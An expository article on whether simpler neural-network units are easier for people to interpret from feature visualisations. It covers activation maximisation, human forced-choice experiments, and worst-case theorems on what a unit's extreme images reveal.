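# Are simpler neural-network units easier for people to interpret from feature visualisations?

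## Units, feature visualisations and the simplicity hypothesis

A feature visualisation is an image that a computer generates to excite one part of a neural network as strongly as possible. Researchers use these images to judge what that part responds to, such as fur, car wheels, or yellow next to black. The technique is a standard tool of interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network gets from its input to its answer, but researchers disagree about how far to trust it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that a visualisation guarantees very little about the part of the network it depicts, unless that part computes a very simple function. This led them to the testable prediction that the simpler the function, the easier people should find it to interpret from the visualisation.

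The relevant experiments use networks that classify photographs. Most of the early experiments used Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, to sort images into a thousand classes. The input to such a network is a list of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes about 150,000 numbers. Each layer then computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. In a convolutional network like Inception V1, a layer has many channels. Each channel applies one filter at every position, producing a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere.

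The word *unit* can mean a single neuron, which is one number in such a grid, or a whole channel, whose grid researchers average into one number. Experiments with human participants mostly use channels. Either way, the unit is a function that takes an image and returns a single number, the unit's activation. Geirhos and colleagues write this as f: [0,1]ᵈ → [0,1], where d is the number of colour values in the image and the activation runs on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) count roughly seven thousand units in Inception V1.

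Researchers study single units in the hope that each one represents a recognisable feature of the image, and that knowing these features will help them trace how units combine into larger circuits. Neuroscientists had a similar hope when they recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. But not every unit represents a single feature. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a unit of GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A network might also spread a feature over many units, in which case a single unit would be the wrong thing to study.

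### Making a feature visualisation

Feature visualisation goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which sought ways to interpret what the upper layers of a network represent. Over the following years, other researchers made the images less noisy. Olah and colleagues combined these refinements into a single method in 2017, and researchers used or adapted that method in the later experiments with human participants.

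Activation maximisation, as the method is also called, adjusts an image while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. It usually starts from random noise. At each step, the computer runs the image through the network and computes the gradient of the chosen unit's activation, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise if each colour value increased slightly. It then changes every value by a small amount in the direction that raises the activation. The update is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇f(xₜ), where xₜ is the image after t steps, f is the unit's activation and η sets the size of the step. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the image usually activates the unit far more strongly than any real photograph does. Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign produces an image that drives the activation very low.

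The method works badly in this bare form. It fills the image with fine, meaningless speckle to which the unit still responds strongly. Olah and colleagues call the result a "neural network optical illusion". The speckle seems to arise partly because the operations that shrink the grids from one layer to the next leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. It also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of tiny changes a person would hardly notice.

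So practitioners add regularisation, meaning any constraint that pushes the image towards something more natural. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, though this suppresses real edges along with the noise. At the other extreme, they can restrict the search to images that a generator can produce, where the generator is a second network that models what photographs look like. This gives the most photorealistic results, but nobody can be sure which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator.

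Moving the image about at random takes less computation and is surprisingly effective. Before each step, Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. This favours a patch of fur, which excites the unit wherever it lands, over a speckle pattern that excites the unit only in one exact position. They also reduce the speckle by taking their steps in a coordinate system based on spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours. Their standard run has 2,560 steps.

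A single image may show only part of what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise several images together and add a diversity term that favours differences between them. For one unit of GoogLeNet, the single visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The diverse batch contained images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to the texture of fur. A check against real photographs broadly confirmed this. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

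None of these settings follows from theory. Geirhos and colleagues ran 512 steps by default, but for one figure they stopped at whichever step looked best, and said there was no principled way to choose. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet did not work well on the other networks they tested, and that the best setting could differ even between two units in the same layer. They replaced the fixed settings with an automatic search for each unit. If a person can't make sense of a visualisation, the unit may be complicated or the settings may be poor, which makes it harder to judge which units are easy to interpret.

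### Natural exemplars

The obvious alternative to generating images by optimisation is to use natural exemplars, the real photographs that activate a unit most and least. To find them, a researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network and sorts them by the unit's activation. The exemplars vary without an added diversity term, and the sorted list also shows which photographs activate the unit moderately.

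The photographs that most activate a unit can be hard to interpret because features often occur together in photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would show birds, and a viewer could not easily tell whether the unit was responding to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky behind. Optimised images should make this clearer, since optimisation should add a beak only if beaks raise the activation. Olah and colleagues' main argument for the method is that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause.

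### Three readings of the hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues write that "the simpler a function is, the easier it should be to interpret" from a feature visualisation. That sentence could express at least three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

The weakest version of the hypothesis is that, across the units of an existing network, the simplicity of a unit's function correlates with how well people interpret the unit. Geirhos and colleagues tested this version using a measure of simplicity based on how straight a path the optimisation takes. They found a correlation, which they regard as preliminary evidence.

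A stronger claim is that simplicity itself makes units easier to interpret, so that making a unit's function simpler, and changing nothing else, would help people interpret it. Simplicity and interpretability could be correlated even if this were false. For example, units that respond to plain colours might be close to linear, and people might recognise them easily because colours are familiar. Interpretability scores would then rise with simplicity across the network, but a simpler version of a unit for dogs' faces might be no easier to interpret than the original. Testing the causal claim therefore requires changing the network itself. Geirhos and colleagues propose enforcing more linearity, through the architecture or a penalty during training, and measuring whether people's performance improves.

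The last claim is that interpretability researchers should prefer simple units. They could do this by choosing simple units to study or by training networks that contain more of them. The correlation is enough for finding units that are easy to interpret. Retraining a network for this purpose helps only if simplicity itself makes units easier to interpret, and researchers would also need to know how much accuracy the network would lose. Even without retraining, researchers who study only simple units would miss most of the network's computation if the complicated units perform it.

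"Simple" in this debate often means "linear". A unit is linear (strictly, affine) in the input pixels if it multiplies each colour value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant: f(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w for every image. Activation maximisation therefore pushes each colour value in the same direction at every step, whatever the starting image, and the finished picture shows the pattern of the weights.

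Interpretability researchers also use "linearity" to mean that networks store concepts as directions, which is different from the simplicity in the hypothesis. The activations of all the units in a layer are the coordinates of a point in what Olah and colleagues call activation space, and a direction in this space is a weighted combination of units. For example, when they added a unit that responds to mosaics to one that responds to black-and-white images, the visualisation of the sum was a black-and-white mosaic. But a layer's activations are computed from the pixels through all the earlier layers, so a concept can be a direction in activation space and still be a highly nonlinear function of the image. Evidence that concepts are directions therefore does not show that the units, or the directions, are simple in the sense the hypothesis requires.

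### The forced-choice task

Testing the hypothesis requires a numerical measure of how well people interpret a unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that usually provides this measure. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later ran the task on a much larger scale.

The participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit very strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it very weakly or negatively on the other. Depending on the condition, the references are feature visualisations or natural exemplars. In the middle are two new photographs, the query images, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the photograph that belongs with the strongly activating set and rates their confidence from one to three. Participants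 don't need to know what a unit is; Borowski and colleagues told their lay participants that the strongly activating pictures were the "favorite images" of a computer program.

The participants in the 2023 version were paid workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit in each condition. Every worker did at least five practice trials and then 40 real ones, mixed with five trials that had obvious answers. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed too many of the obvious trials, finished implausibly fast or nearly always chose the same position on the screen. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the checks.

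The share of correct answers is the unit's interpretability score. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect performance gives 1. A score can fall below 0.5 through bad luck or because the references mislead people. With 30 answers, a unit whose true score is 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.07, so two units that score 0.75 and 0.85 may well be equally easy to interpret. This noise weakens any correlation between the scores and other properties of the units, including simplicity.

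The task is also easy by design, because the query images come from the far ends of the unit's activation range, where the difference between them should be clearest. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made it slightly harder for two networks by drawing the queries from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, and performance with feature visualisations fell close to chance. A high score therefore shows that people can recognise what activates the unit most, but not that they could predict its activation for an ordinary photograph.

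### What the first experiments found

Borowski and colleagues intended natural exemplars as a baseline for feature visualisations. In their first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels of Inception V1. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with feature visualisations, in 92% with natural exemplars, and at close to chance without any references. They were also more confident with natural exemplars than with feature visualisations and, on the trials they got right, almost four seconds faster on average.

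A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 other channels, found a wider gap, with 72% accuracy for visualisations and 91% for photographs. Thirteen of the participants were lay people, and they did about as well as the experts. The number of reference images mattered more than expertise. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy dropped to about 64% with a visualisation and 73% with a photograph. In the first experiment, Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen channels with channels chosen because their visualisations looked especially clear, and found no significant difference.

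One objection to the comparison is that the query images were also photographs, so natural reference images had an advantage simply because they looked more like the queries. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to help people understand how a network treats natural inputs, so photographs are the right test. This seems a fair defence of the practical result, but it leaves open how much of the gap arises because people find it easier to match photographs with photographs, and how much because the visualisations lack information.

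The task also did not test the main argument for optimisation, which was about causes. A participant could match birds with birds without learning that the unit responds only to the feathers. The same group therefore devised a harder test, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit and had to pick the copy that activated it more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye rather than the whole head should pick the copy in which the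 eye is visible.

Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. They were right in 68% of trials with feature visualisations and 60% with no references. They were right in 66 to 67% of trials with natural exemplars, with a mixture of exemplars and visualisations, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Accuracy was significantly lower without references, but did not differ significantly among the four kinds of reference. To check the crowd workers' effort, two of the researchers did every trial themselves, and they scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

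People do fairly well without references because the photographs themselves give hints. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible is correct 63% of the time, as is always choosing the one whose square hides the more uniform patch. People shown visualisations scored only about five percentage points higher than these rules, which use no information about the unit. The occluding square had a fixed size, and a finer intervention might reveal understanding that this one missed. Still, visualisations gave no advantage over plain photographs, as they should have if they isolated causes as well as their advocates supposed.

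Accuracy in the occlusion test depended much more on the unit than on the kind of reference. People did very well in every condition for one unit, which apparently responded to yellow and black together, but they were near chance for many others and clearly below it for one. Borowski and colleagues had compared the easiest and hardest channels in their own study. The easy ones seemed to show clear shapes or parts of objects, while the hard ones had very diverse reference images or showed features that match no human concept. This pattern doesn't clearly support the simplicity hypothesis. A part of an object, such as a dog's snout, is familiar to people, but a function that detects snouts at any position and in any light is much more complex than a weighted sum of pixels.

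## What a function's extreme points reveal about the rest of it

Feature visualisation searches for the highest or lowest point of a function. In general, the location of a function's peak reveals very little about its values elsewhere, yet researchers use visualisations to learn what a unit does across all images. Geirhos and colleagues asked what an observer must already know about the unit to make that inference safely.

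### The formal question

The theory gives the method its best chance by supposing that the optimisation succeeds perfectly. For a unit f, the visualisation then consists of the image x_min with the lowest activation, the image x_max with the highest, and the two activations themselves:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

This is in one respect more than the participants in the forced-choice task receive, since nobody tells them the activations.

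The observer needs some rule, which Geirhos and colleagues call a decoder, to turn these four items into predictions about other images. A decoder D takes the four items and returns a function that gives a predicted activation for every possible image. It could be a person's intuition, a computer program or a rule that nobody has thought of yet. The observer may also know in advance that f belongs to some class of functions, and may choose the decoder to suit. But all the negative results depend on the fact that if two functions have the same visualisation, any decoder receives the same input for both and must make the same predictions for both.

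The theory has three standards of prediction. The observer may have to predict a new image's activation exactly, or to within some small error ε. The least demanding standard is to say whether the activation is nearer to f_max or to f_min, that is, above or below the halfway value (f_min + f_max)/2. This resembles the forced-choice task, except that the task uses only images from the far ends of the activation range. Under every standard, a decoder's error is its error on its worst image. A decoder that is off by 0.5 on one image and perfect on all the others therefore has an error of 0.5.

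Geirhos and colleagues arrange their answers by what the observer knows about the unit, from nothing at all to the knowledge that it never changes:

| What the observer knows about f | Exact activation? | Within a small error? | Nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| A neural network computes it | No | No | No |
| A neural network trained to minimise its average error computes it | No | No | No |
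| Lipschitz: it changes no faster than a known rate L | No | No | Only for small L |
| Piecewise affine: it consists of linear pieces that meet at bends | No | No | No |
| Monotonic: it never falls when an input rises | No | No | No |
| Convex: it never rises above the straight line between two of its points | No | No | No |
| Affine, with more than one input | No | No | No |
| Affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
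| Constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in this table means that for almost every f in the class, there is another function in the class with the same visualisation that the decoder gets badly wrong. Affine functions with several inputs have more exceptions than the other classes. Some predictions can still be right under a "no", because a decoder could always return one particular function that fits the visualisation, and the unit might be that function. A "yes" is much stronger, because it means that a single decoder recovers every function in the class at every input.

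### Two functions with the same extremes

One guess is always fairly safe. Suppose the decoder predicts the halfway value, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every image. The true activation lies somewhere between f_min and f_max, so it can't be further from the halfway value than half the distance between them:

|f(x) − (f_min + f_max)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2.

This is Proposition 1 of the theory, and the line above is its full proof. For a unit whose activations run from 0 to 1, the decoder predicts 0.5 for every input and is never off by more than 0.5. It uses the two activations but neither picture. If the pictures are informative, a decoder that uses them should be able to guarantee a smaller maximum error.

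Theorem 1 shows that it can't, for black boxes, neural networks, trained neural networks, piecewise affine functions and monotonic functions. The idea is easiest to see with a single input x between 0 and 1, which might be the brightness of a one-pixel image. Consider two units:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1), which stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1;

f₂(x) = min(1, 2x), which rises steadily to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there.

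f₁ and f₂ both output 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white pixel, and neither goes outside that range, so they have the same visualisation. For a mid-grey pixel, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. The decoder has to make the same prediction, p, for both functions, which misses f₁ by p and f₂ by 1 − p. These errors add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. The halfway guess already guaranteed an error of no more than 0.5, and the visualisations do not improve on that guarantee.

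The general proof follows the same steps. For any f with one input, we can construct two functions that have the same visualisation as f. One stays at f_min until midway between the two extreme points and then climbs to f_max, while the other has already reached f_max by midway. At the midway point they differ by f_max − f_min, so whatever the decoder predicts there, its errors on the two functions add up to at least that much, and one of the errors is at least half of it.

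Because f₁ is 0 all the way from x = 0 to x = 0.5, the black pixel is only one of its many minima. A real optimiser might return a dark grey pixel instead, which would reveal the difference between the two functions. This problem disappears if f₁ rises from 0 to 0.01 over the first half and then to 1, while f₂ rises from 0 to 0.99 over the first half and then to 1. Each function now has a single minimum, at black, and a single maximum, at white. At mid-grey their values are 0.01 and 0.99, so any prediction misses one of them by at least 0.49, and shrinking the two rises of 0.01 brings this error as close to 0.5 as one likes. The decoder also fails the easiest standard, because it must give the same answer for both units, but the value at mid-grey is nearer the minimum for f₁ and nearer the maximum for f₂. Theorem 2 establishes this for the same classes and also for convex functions.

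Both counterexamples are ordinary functions, monotonic and made of two straight pieces. A network with a single hidden ReLU, a common type of unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, can compute either of them, as ReLU(2x − 1) or 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x). Training could also produce either function. If the label for input x is 1 with probability f₁(x) and 0 otherwise, a network that minimises its squared error on such data should output the average label for each x, which is f₁(x). Labels that are 1 with probability f₂(x) would lead to f₂ in the same way.

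The argument also holds for images with more than one pixel. Suppose a unit applies the sloped version of f₁ to each colour value of an image and averages the results. Its output is lowest for an all-black image, highest for an all-white one, and almost at its minimum for uniform grey. A unit built the same way from f₂ has identical visualisations, but its output for uniform grey is almost at its maximum.

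The example also shows a gap in an early argument for the method. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues started the optimisation for each unit from nine random images and found that most starts led to roughly the same picture. They inferred that each unit seemed to have a single peak, and that displaying this peak characterises the unit's behaviour well. The sloped versions of f₁ and f₂ also have a single peak, and every start would lead to the same white pixel. Agreement between starts is good evidence that the optimiser has found the peak, but it doesn't show how the function behaves away from it.

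### Convex, smooth and one-input functions

Convexity is a strong assumption, and it excludes f₂, which rises and then levels off. The proof for convex functions (Theorem 3) therefore compares f₁ with the straight line f(x) = x. The two differ by 0.5 at x = 0.5, so any prediction is off by at least 0.25 for one of them. In general, the guaranteed error is at least a quarter of the range, compared with half in the earlier theorem.

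Even when a unit is known to be convex, the possible error can be close to a half. The proof gives a quarter only because of the particular pair of functions it uses. A function that stays at 0 until x = 0.9 and then climbs steeply to 1 is also convex. At x = 0.9 it differs from the straight line by 0.9, so any prediction there must be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of the two. Moving the bend closer to 1 brings this error towards a half. The nearer-end prediction can also fail for convex units, since at x = 0.7 the straight line has the value 0.7 and f₁ has the value 0.4.

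A limit on steepness helps more, at least with one input. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Both f₁ and f₂ have a slope of 2 where they rise, so they remain possible for any observer who knows only that L is 2 or more. Theorem 4 states the general condition. The decoder can do no better than the halfway guess whenever

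2(f_max − f_min) ≤ L · |x_max − x_min|,

or in words, whenever L is at least twice the average slope between the two extreme points.

For smaller values of L, reliability does improve gradually as the function becomes simpler. In the running example, the activation has to rise from 0 at black to 1 at white, so L must be at least 1. If L is 1, the function must be a straight line, so the observer knows all of it. If L is 1.5, the function can deviate from that line, but not far, and a decoder that predicts the middle of the permitted band is never off by more than 0.25. For L between 1 and 2, the best guaranteed error is (L − 1)/2.

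Theorem 8 gives the fully positive result, which covers constant functions and affine functions of one input. The constant case is trivial. For f(x) = ax + b, only one straight line passes through the two extreme points. Its slope is a = (f_max − f_min)/(x_max − x_min), and b follows from either point.

With just two inputs, units can share their extreme points and still differ elsewhere. In an image of two pixels with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, the units x₁ and 1 − x₂ both give 0 at (0, 1), where the first pixel is black and the second white, and 1 at (1, 0). At (1, 1), where both pixels are white, the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0. The small-slope repair makes the extreme points unique here too. The units 0.99x₁ + 0.01(1 − x₂) and 0.01x₁ + 0.99(1 − x₂) each have a single minimum at (0, 1) and a single maximum at (1, 0), but they give 0.99 and 0.01 at (1, 1). The visualisation shows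 that the unit responds to a bright first pixel and a dark second one, but not which of the two matters more.

Geirhos and colleagues state their theorem for extremes at these two corners, but extremes on the other diagonal don't determine the rest of the function either. The units x₁ and x₂ both reach their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), yet at (1, 0) x₁ is at its maximum and x₂ is at its minimum.

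The two-pixel example also weakens the one promising entry among the "no" rows. To extend the Lipschitz results to several inputs, Geirhos and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two images by the largest difference in any single pixel. By that measure, x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have L = 1, the value that determined the function completely when there was only one input. Yet at (1, 1) the first function gives 1 and the second gives 0. Both are possible because that image is a distance of 1 from both extremes, so the limit on steepness permits any activation from 0 to 1 there.

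The Lipschitz constant L still gives a guarantee near the two extreme points. If an image lies within a distance of (f_max − f_min)/(2L) of x_max, its activation must be nearer the maximum than the minimum, and the reverse holds around x_min. These two regions grow as L shrinks. Geirhos and colleagues take their results to indicate that visualisations become more reliable in networks with a sufficiently small Lipschitz constant. But even with L = 1 and activations from 0 to 1, a photograph falls outside the region around a visualisation if just one of its 150,000 colour values differs from the visualisation's by more than 0.5.

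### Linear units and the limits on the image

Affine units fail even though the picture of a linear unit is supposed to show its weights. Whether it does depends on the limits placed on the optimiser. The activation w·x + b grows without bound as the image moves in the direction of w, so the optimiser needs some limit, and different limits produce different pictures.

Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of the image, ‖x‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The weighted sum can be written as

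w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the image and the weights when both are treated as arrows in a space with one dimension per pixel. If ‖x‖ must equal some number ρ, then θ is the only thing left to choose, and the activation is highest when θ is zero. The best image is therefore x_max = ρw/‖w‖, which is an exact copy of the weights up to an overall scale. The worst image is its negative.

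The two activations determine b and ‖w‖, which the picture does not show. Since f_max = b + ρ‖w‖ and f_min = b − ρ‖w‖, b is halfway between the two activations and ‖w‖ is their difference divided by 2ρ. Under this constraint, the observer therefore knows every weight and the constant, and can calculate a linear unit's activation for any image, however many pixels there are.

Suppose instead that each colour value must stay between 0 and 1, as in an ordinary digital image and in Geirhos and colleagues' theorems. The activation is a sum of separate terms wᵢxᵢ, so the optimiser can set each xᵢ independently. It sets xᵢ to 1 where the weight is positive and to 0 where the weight is negative. A weight of 0.001 and a weight of 10 both produce full brightness, so the picture shows only the signs of the weights. The difference f_max − f_min adds only the sum of their sizes. For a colour image of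 224 by 224 pixels, the observer learns 150,528 signs but almost nothing about the individual sizes. The disagreement between x₁ and 1 − x₂ is the smallest case of this.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives one formula that covers both limits and others. A limit on length yields the weights, a limit on each coordinate yields their signs, and a limit on the sum of the absolute pixel values yields only the pixel or pixels with the largest weight. The visualisation of the same linear unit could therefore be a detailed picture, a pattern of saturated pixels or a single dot.

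A pixel limit can make the optimal pattern look meaningless even for a simple classifier that works well. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, which is a linear function followed by a fixed squashing step, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified only 1.6% of the digits. They then displayed the signs of its weights, which form the pattern that changes the output most when every pixel may change by the same amount. They judged the pattern "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. They did not test this on participants, but the result is still awkward for the simplicity hypothesis, because a trained image classifier can hardly be simpler than this one.

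Practical visualisations fall between the two limits. Erhan and colleagues got worse results for handwritten digits when they kept the pixel values between 0 and 1, which fits the algebra. Before any pixel reaches its limit, t steps of plain gradient ascent on a linear unit give the image x₀ + tηw, which is the starting noise plus an increasingly strong copy of the weights. The pixels with the largest weights then saturate first, and the others follow until only the signs of the weights are left. So how much of the weights a viewer can see depends on when the run stops.

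Regularisation can help recover a linear unit's weights, whether or not it makes the picture look more natural. If the optimiser maximises w·x − λ‖x‖², where λ sets the strength of a penalty on length, the solution is w/(2λ), again a copy of the weights up to scale, provided that its values stay within the pixel limits. The same linear unit can therefore pass or fail the test of recoverability depending on how the optimiser is regularised.

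### From the theorems to the prediction

The theory reasonably suggests that simpler functions should be easier to interpret, but the theorems don't imply it.

The table barely distinguishes simpler functions from more complex ones. Its row for affine functions of one input never applies to a real unit, because every unit in an image network has many inputs. In the remaining rows, the answer is "no" for everything from black boxes to affine functions, apart from the limited exception for small L. The only unqualified "yes" is for constant units, which nobody needs to interpret. Monotonic and convex functions get the same answer as arbitrary ones, although they are far simpler. A reader who had only the table would predict that nearly all units are equally hard to interpret.

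The rows also describe what the observer knows about the unit, not what the unit is. An affine unit is also piecewise affine, and it is a black box to anyone who hasn't inspected it. If the observer doesn't know that the unit is affine, the decoder has to allow for all the other functions with the same visualisation. Making a unit simpler therefore doesn't strengthen the guarantee unless the observer knows, or happens to assume, that the unit is simple. The prediction needs a further premise about what people expect of unknown functions.

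The largest gap is between the worst case and the typical one. Suppose an observer of f₁ and f₂ judges a pixel to be nearer the maximum whenever x is above 0.5. The activation of f₁ passes the halfway value at x = 0.75, so the observer is wrong only between 0.5 and 0.75. The activation of f₂ passes it at x = 0.25, so the observer is wrong only between 0.25 and 0.5. If the inputs are spread evenly, the rule is right 75% of the time for both units, although it correctly counts as a failure for both under the theorem.

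The forced-choice task is easier still. If a monotonic function of one input is lowest at black and highest at white, the brighter of two pixels never has the lower activation. An observer who always picks the brighter pixel would get a perfect interpretability score on every such unit, even though the table has "no" in all three columns for monotonic functions.

Something similar holds for linear units under pixel limits. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the colour values vary independently and by equal amounts. If a decoder takes the sign of each weight from the visualisation and treats all the weights as equally large, its predictions would correlate with the true activations at √(2/π), or about 0.8. The figure would differ for real images, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent. Still, a visualisation can provide a good deal of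 information about a unit's response to most images, even if it provides no guarantee for the worst one.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that their result does not conflict with the experiments of Borowski and colleagues, whose participants did much better than chance. An observer may happen to predict a particular unit well, but for every unit that the observer predicts correctly, the same class contains another with the same visualisation that the observer gets wrong. They compare this to the "no free lunch" results in machine learning, which show that no learning method beats the others on every possible problem. They argue that an observer who is well above chance on one function would be well below chance on another, and currently cannot know in advance which kind of function they are looking at.

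This is right for black boxes. If we flip the activations of any function f for every image except x_min and x_max, the visualisation stays the same, but every correct nearer-end prediction about f becomes incorrect. However, the new function must jump from one end of its range towards the other right next to each extreme image. Simpler classes of function exclude such jumps, so predictions about them need not fail so badly. The observer in the one-pixel example was above chance on both functions, and would be on every monotonic function with the same extremes. The theorems guarantee a bad image for some function in the class, but not enough bad images to pull the observer below chance.

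This gives the simplicity hypothesis some support that the table doesn't. Knowing that a function is monotonic doesn't reduce the worst-case error, but it reduces the average error considerably. An argument that simpler units are easier to interpret would have to be about average error, and so about which functions networks learn and which images people see. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis and that it may be possible to go beyond it. They argue that very simple functions are enough for the counterexamples, so they haven't picked complicated functions that training would never produce. This answers the objection that the counterexamples are contrived, but it doesn't show how often the bad cases occur. They ask whether training on ImageNet, or the usual training algorithm, tends to produce benign functions, but they don't answer the question. They have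 also shown that networks can be built whose visualisations are disconnected from their behaviour on natural images, but a deliberately built network is little evidence of what ordinary training produces.

Geirhos and colleagues also extend their argument from feature visualisations to natural exemplars. The argument applies equally to both, because two functions can agree on eighteen reference photographs and disagree on the nineteenth. Yet Borowski and colleagues' participants did clearly better with photographs than with visualisations. The lack of a worst-case guarantee for either kind of image can't explain that difference.

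Even if a unit can be recovered from its visualisation, that would not mean people find it easy to interpret. The decoder that recovers a linear unit from its length-limited visualisation multiplies each of 150,528 weights by the matching colour value and adds up the results, which nobody can do by eye. A person has to recognise something in the picture, and even a perfectly faithful picture of the weights might look like noise.

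How much the uncertainty matters also depends on how much of a unit's effect on the network comes from activations between its extremes. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) proposes measuring this by setting a neuron's activation to zero for one image at a time, recording the change in the network's accuracy and loss, and calculating what share of the total effect comes from the images that activate the neuron most. If all images mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the effect. If nearly all the effect came from the top images, the uncertainty would be less of a problem for feature visualisation, because the neuron would hardly affect the network's output on the images where the theory permits the most confusion.

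In their 2024 ICML poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but advise against relying on it to confirm them. The counterexamples suggest that confirmation could come from intermediate cases, where functions with the same extremes can differ most. If a visualisation shows fur, for example, a researcher could measure the unit's activation for photographs with a little fur, or with textures that resemble it.

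## What it can mean for a unit to be simple

The theorems classify units by how they behave as functions of the pixels. But a unit can also be simple because a short description fits it, or because people learn it easily, and a unit that is simple in one of these senses is often not simple in another. A dog detector is a complicated function of some 150,000 colour values, yet one word describes it. The definition of "simple" therefore determines whether the hypothesis predicts that people will find this unit easy or hard to interpret.

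### Simple as a function of the pixels

The crudest measure of a unit's simplicity is the class of functions it belongs to. Affine functions are simpler than piecewise affine ones because every affine function is also piecewise affine. However, the classes in the theory can't all be ranked this way. Geirhos and colleagues call a function of many inputs monotonic if raising inputs never lowers the output, or never raises it. The affine unit x₁ − x₂ is not monotonic, because its output rises with the first pixel and falls with the second. The classes also barely distinguish the units of a real network. If a network contains only weighted sums, ReLUs and steps that keep the largest of several values, all of its units are piecewise affine.

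The Lipschitz constant L is a number, so it allows finer comparisons, but it measures steepness, not bending. Doubling a unit's activations doubles L without making the unit more complicated, so units need a common scale before their L values can be compared. Suppose the activations run from exactly 0 to 1 on images whose colour values run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the largest difference in any colour value. Then the absolute values of an affine unit's weights must add up to 1, so its L is 1, the lowest possible for any unit with this range of activations. But some nonlinear units also have L = 1, such as max(x₁, x₂), which outputs the larger of two colour values.

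Curvature measures bending directly. All the images that give a unit the same activation form a surface in the space of images, which neuroscientists call an iso-response surface. For an affine unit, the surface is a flat sheet at right angles to the weights. For any other smooth unit f, we can pick an image x on the surface and a direction v of length 1 that runs along it. Apart from its sign, the curvature in that direction is

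κ(v) = vᵀ∇²f(x)v / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where ∇²f(x) contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the image changes. On a circle, this equals one divided by the radius.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the surfaces where a classifier's scores for two classes are equal. They studied these boundaries rather than hidden units, but the definition of curvature is the same. At every boundary point they measured, the surface bent one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, so the average over all directions can be close to zero even when the surface is far from flat.

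A unit can also have flat surfaces without being affine. If it computes a weighted sum and then applies a ReLU, or any other function of one number, the function changes the spacing of the surfaces but leaves them flat, as *Understanding neurons using response geometry* (2021) explains.

Neuroscientists use the shape of these surfaces to work out what a neuron computes. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) describes an experiment in which Horwitz and Hass mapped these surfaces for neurons in the primary visual cortex by varying the colour of a stimulus. Some surfaces were flat, while others were shaped like ellipsoids or cups. The shape indicated whether the neuron combined its colour inputs linearly.

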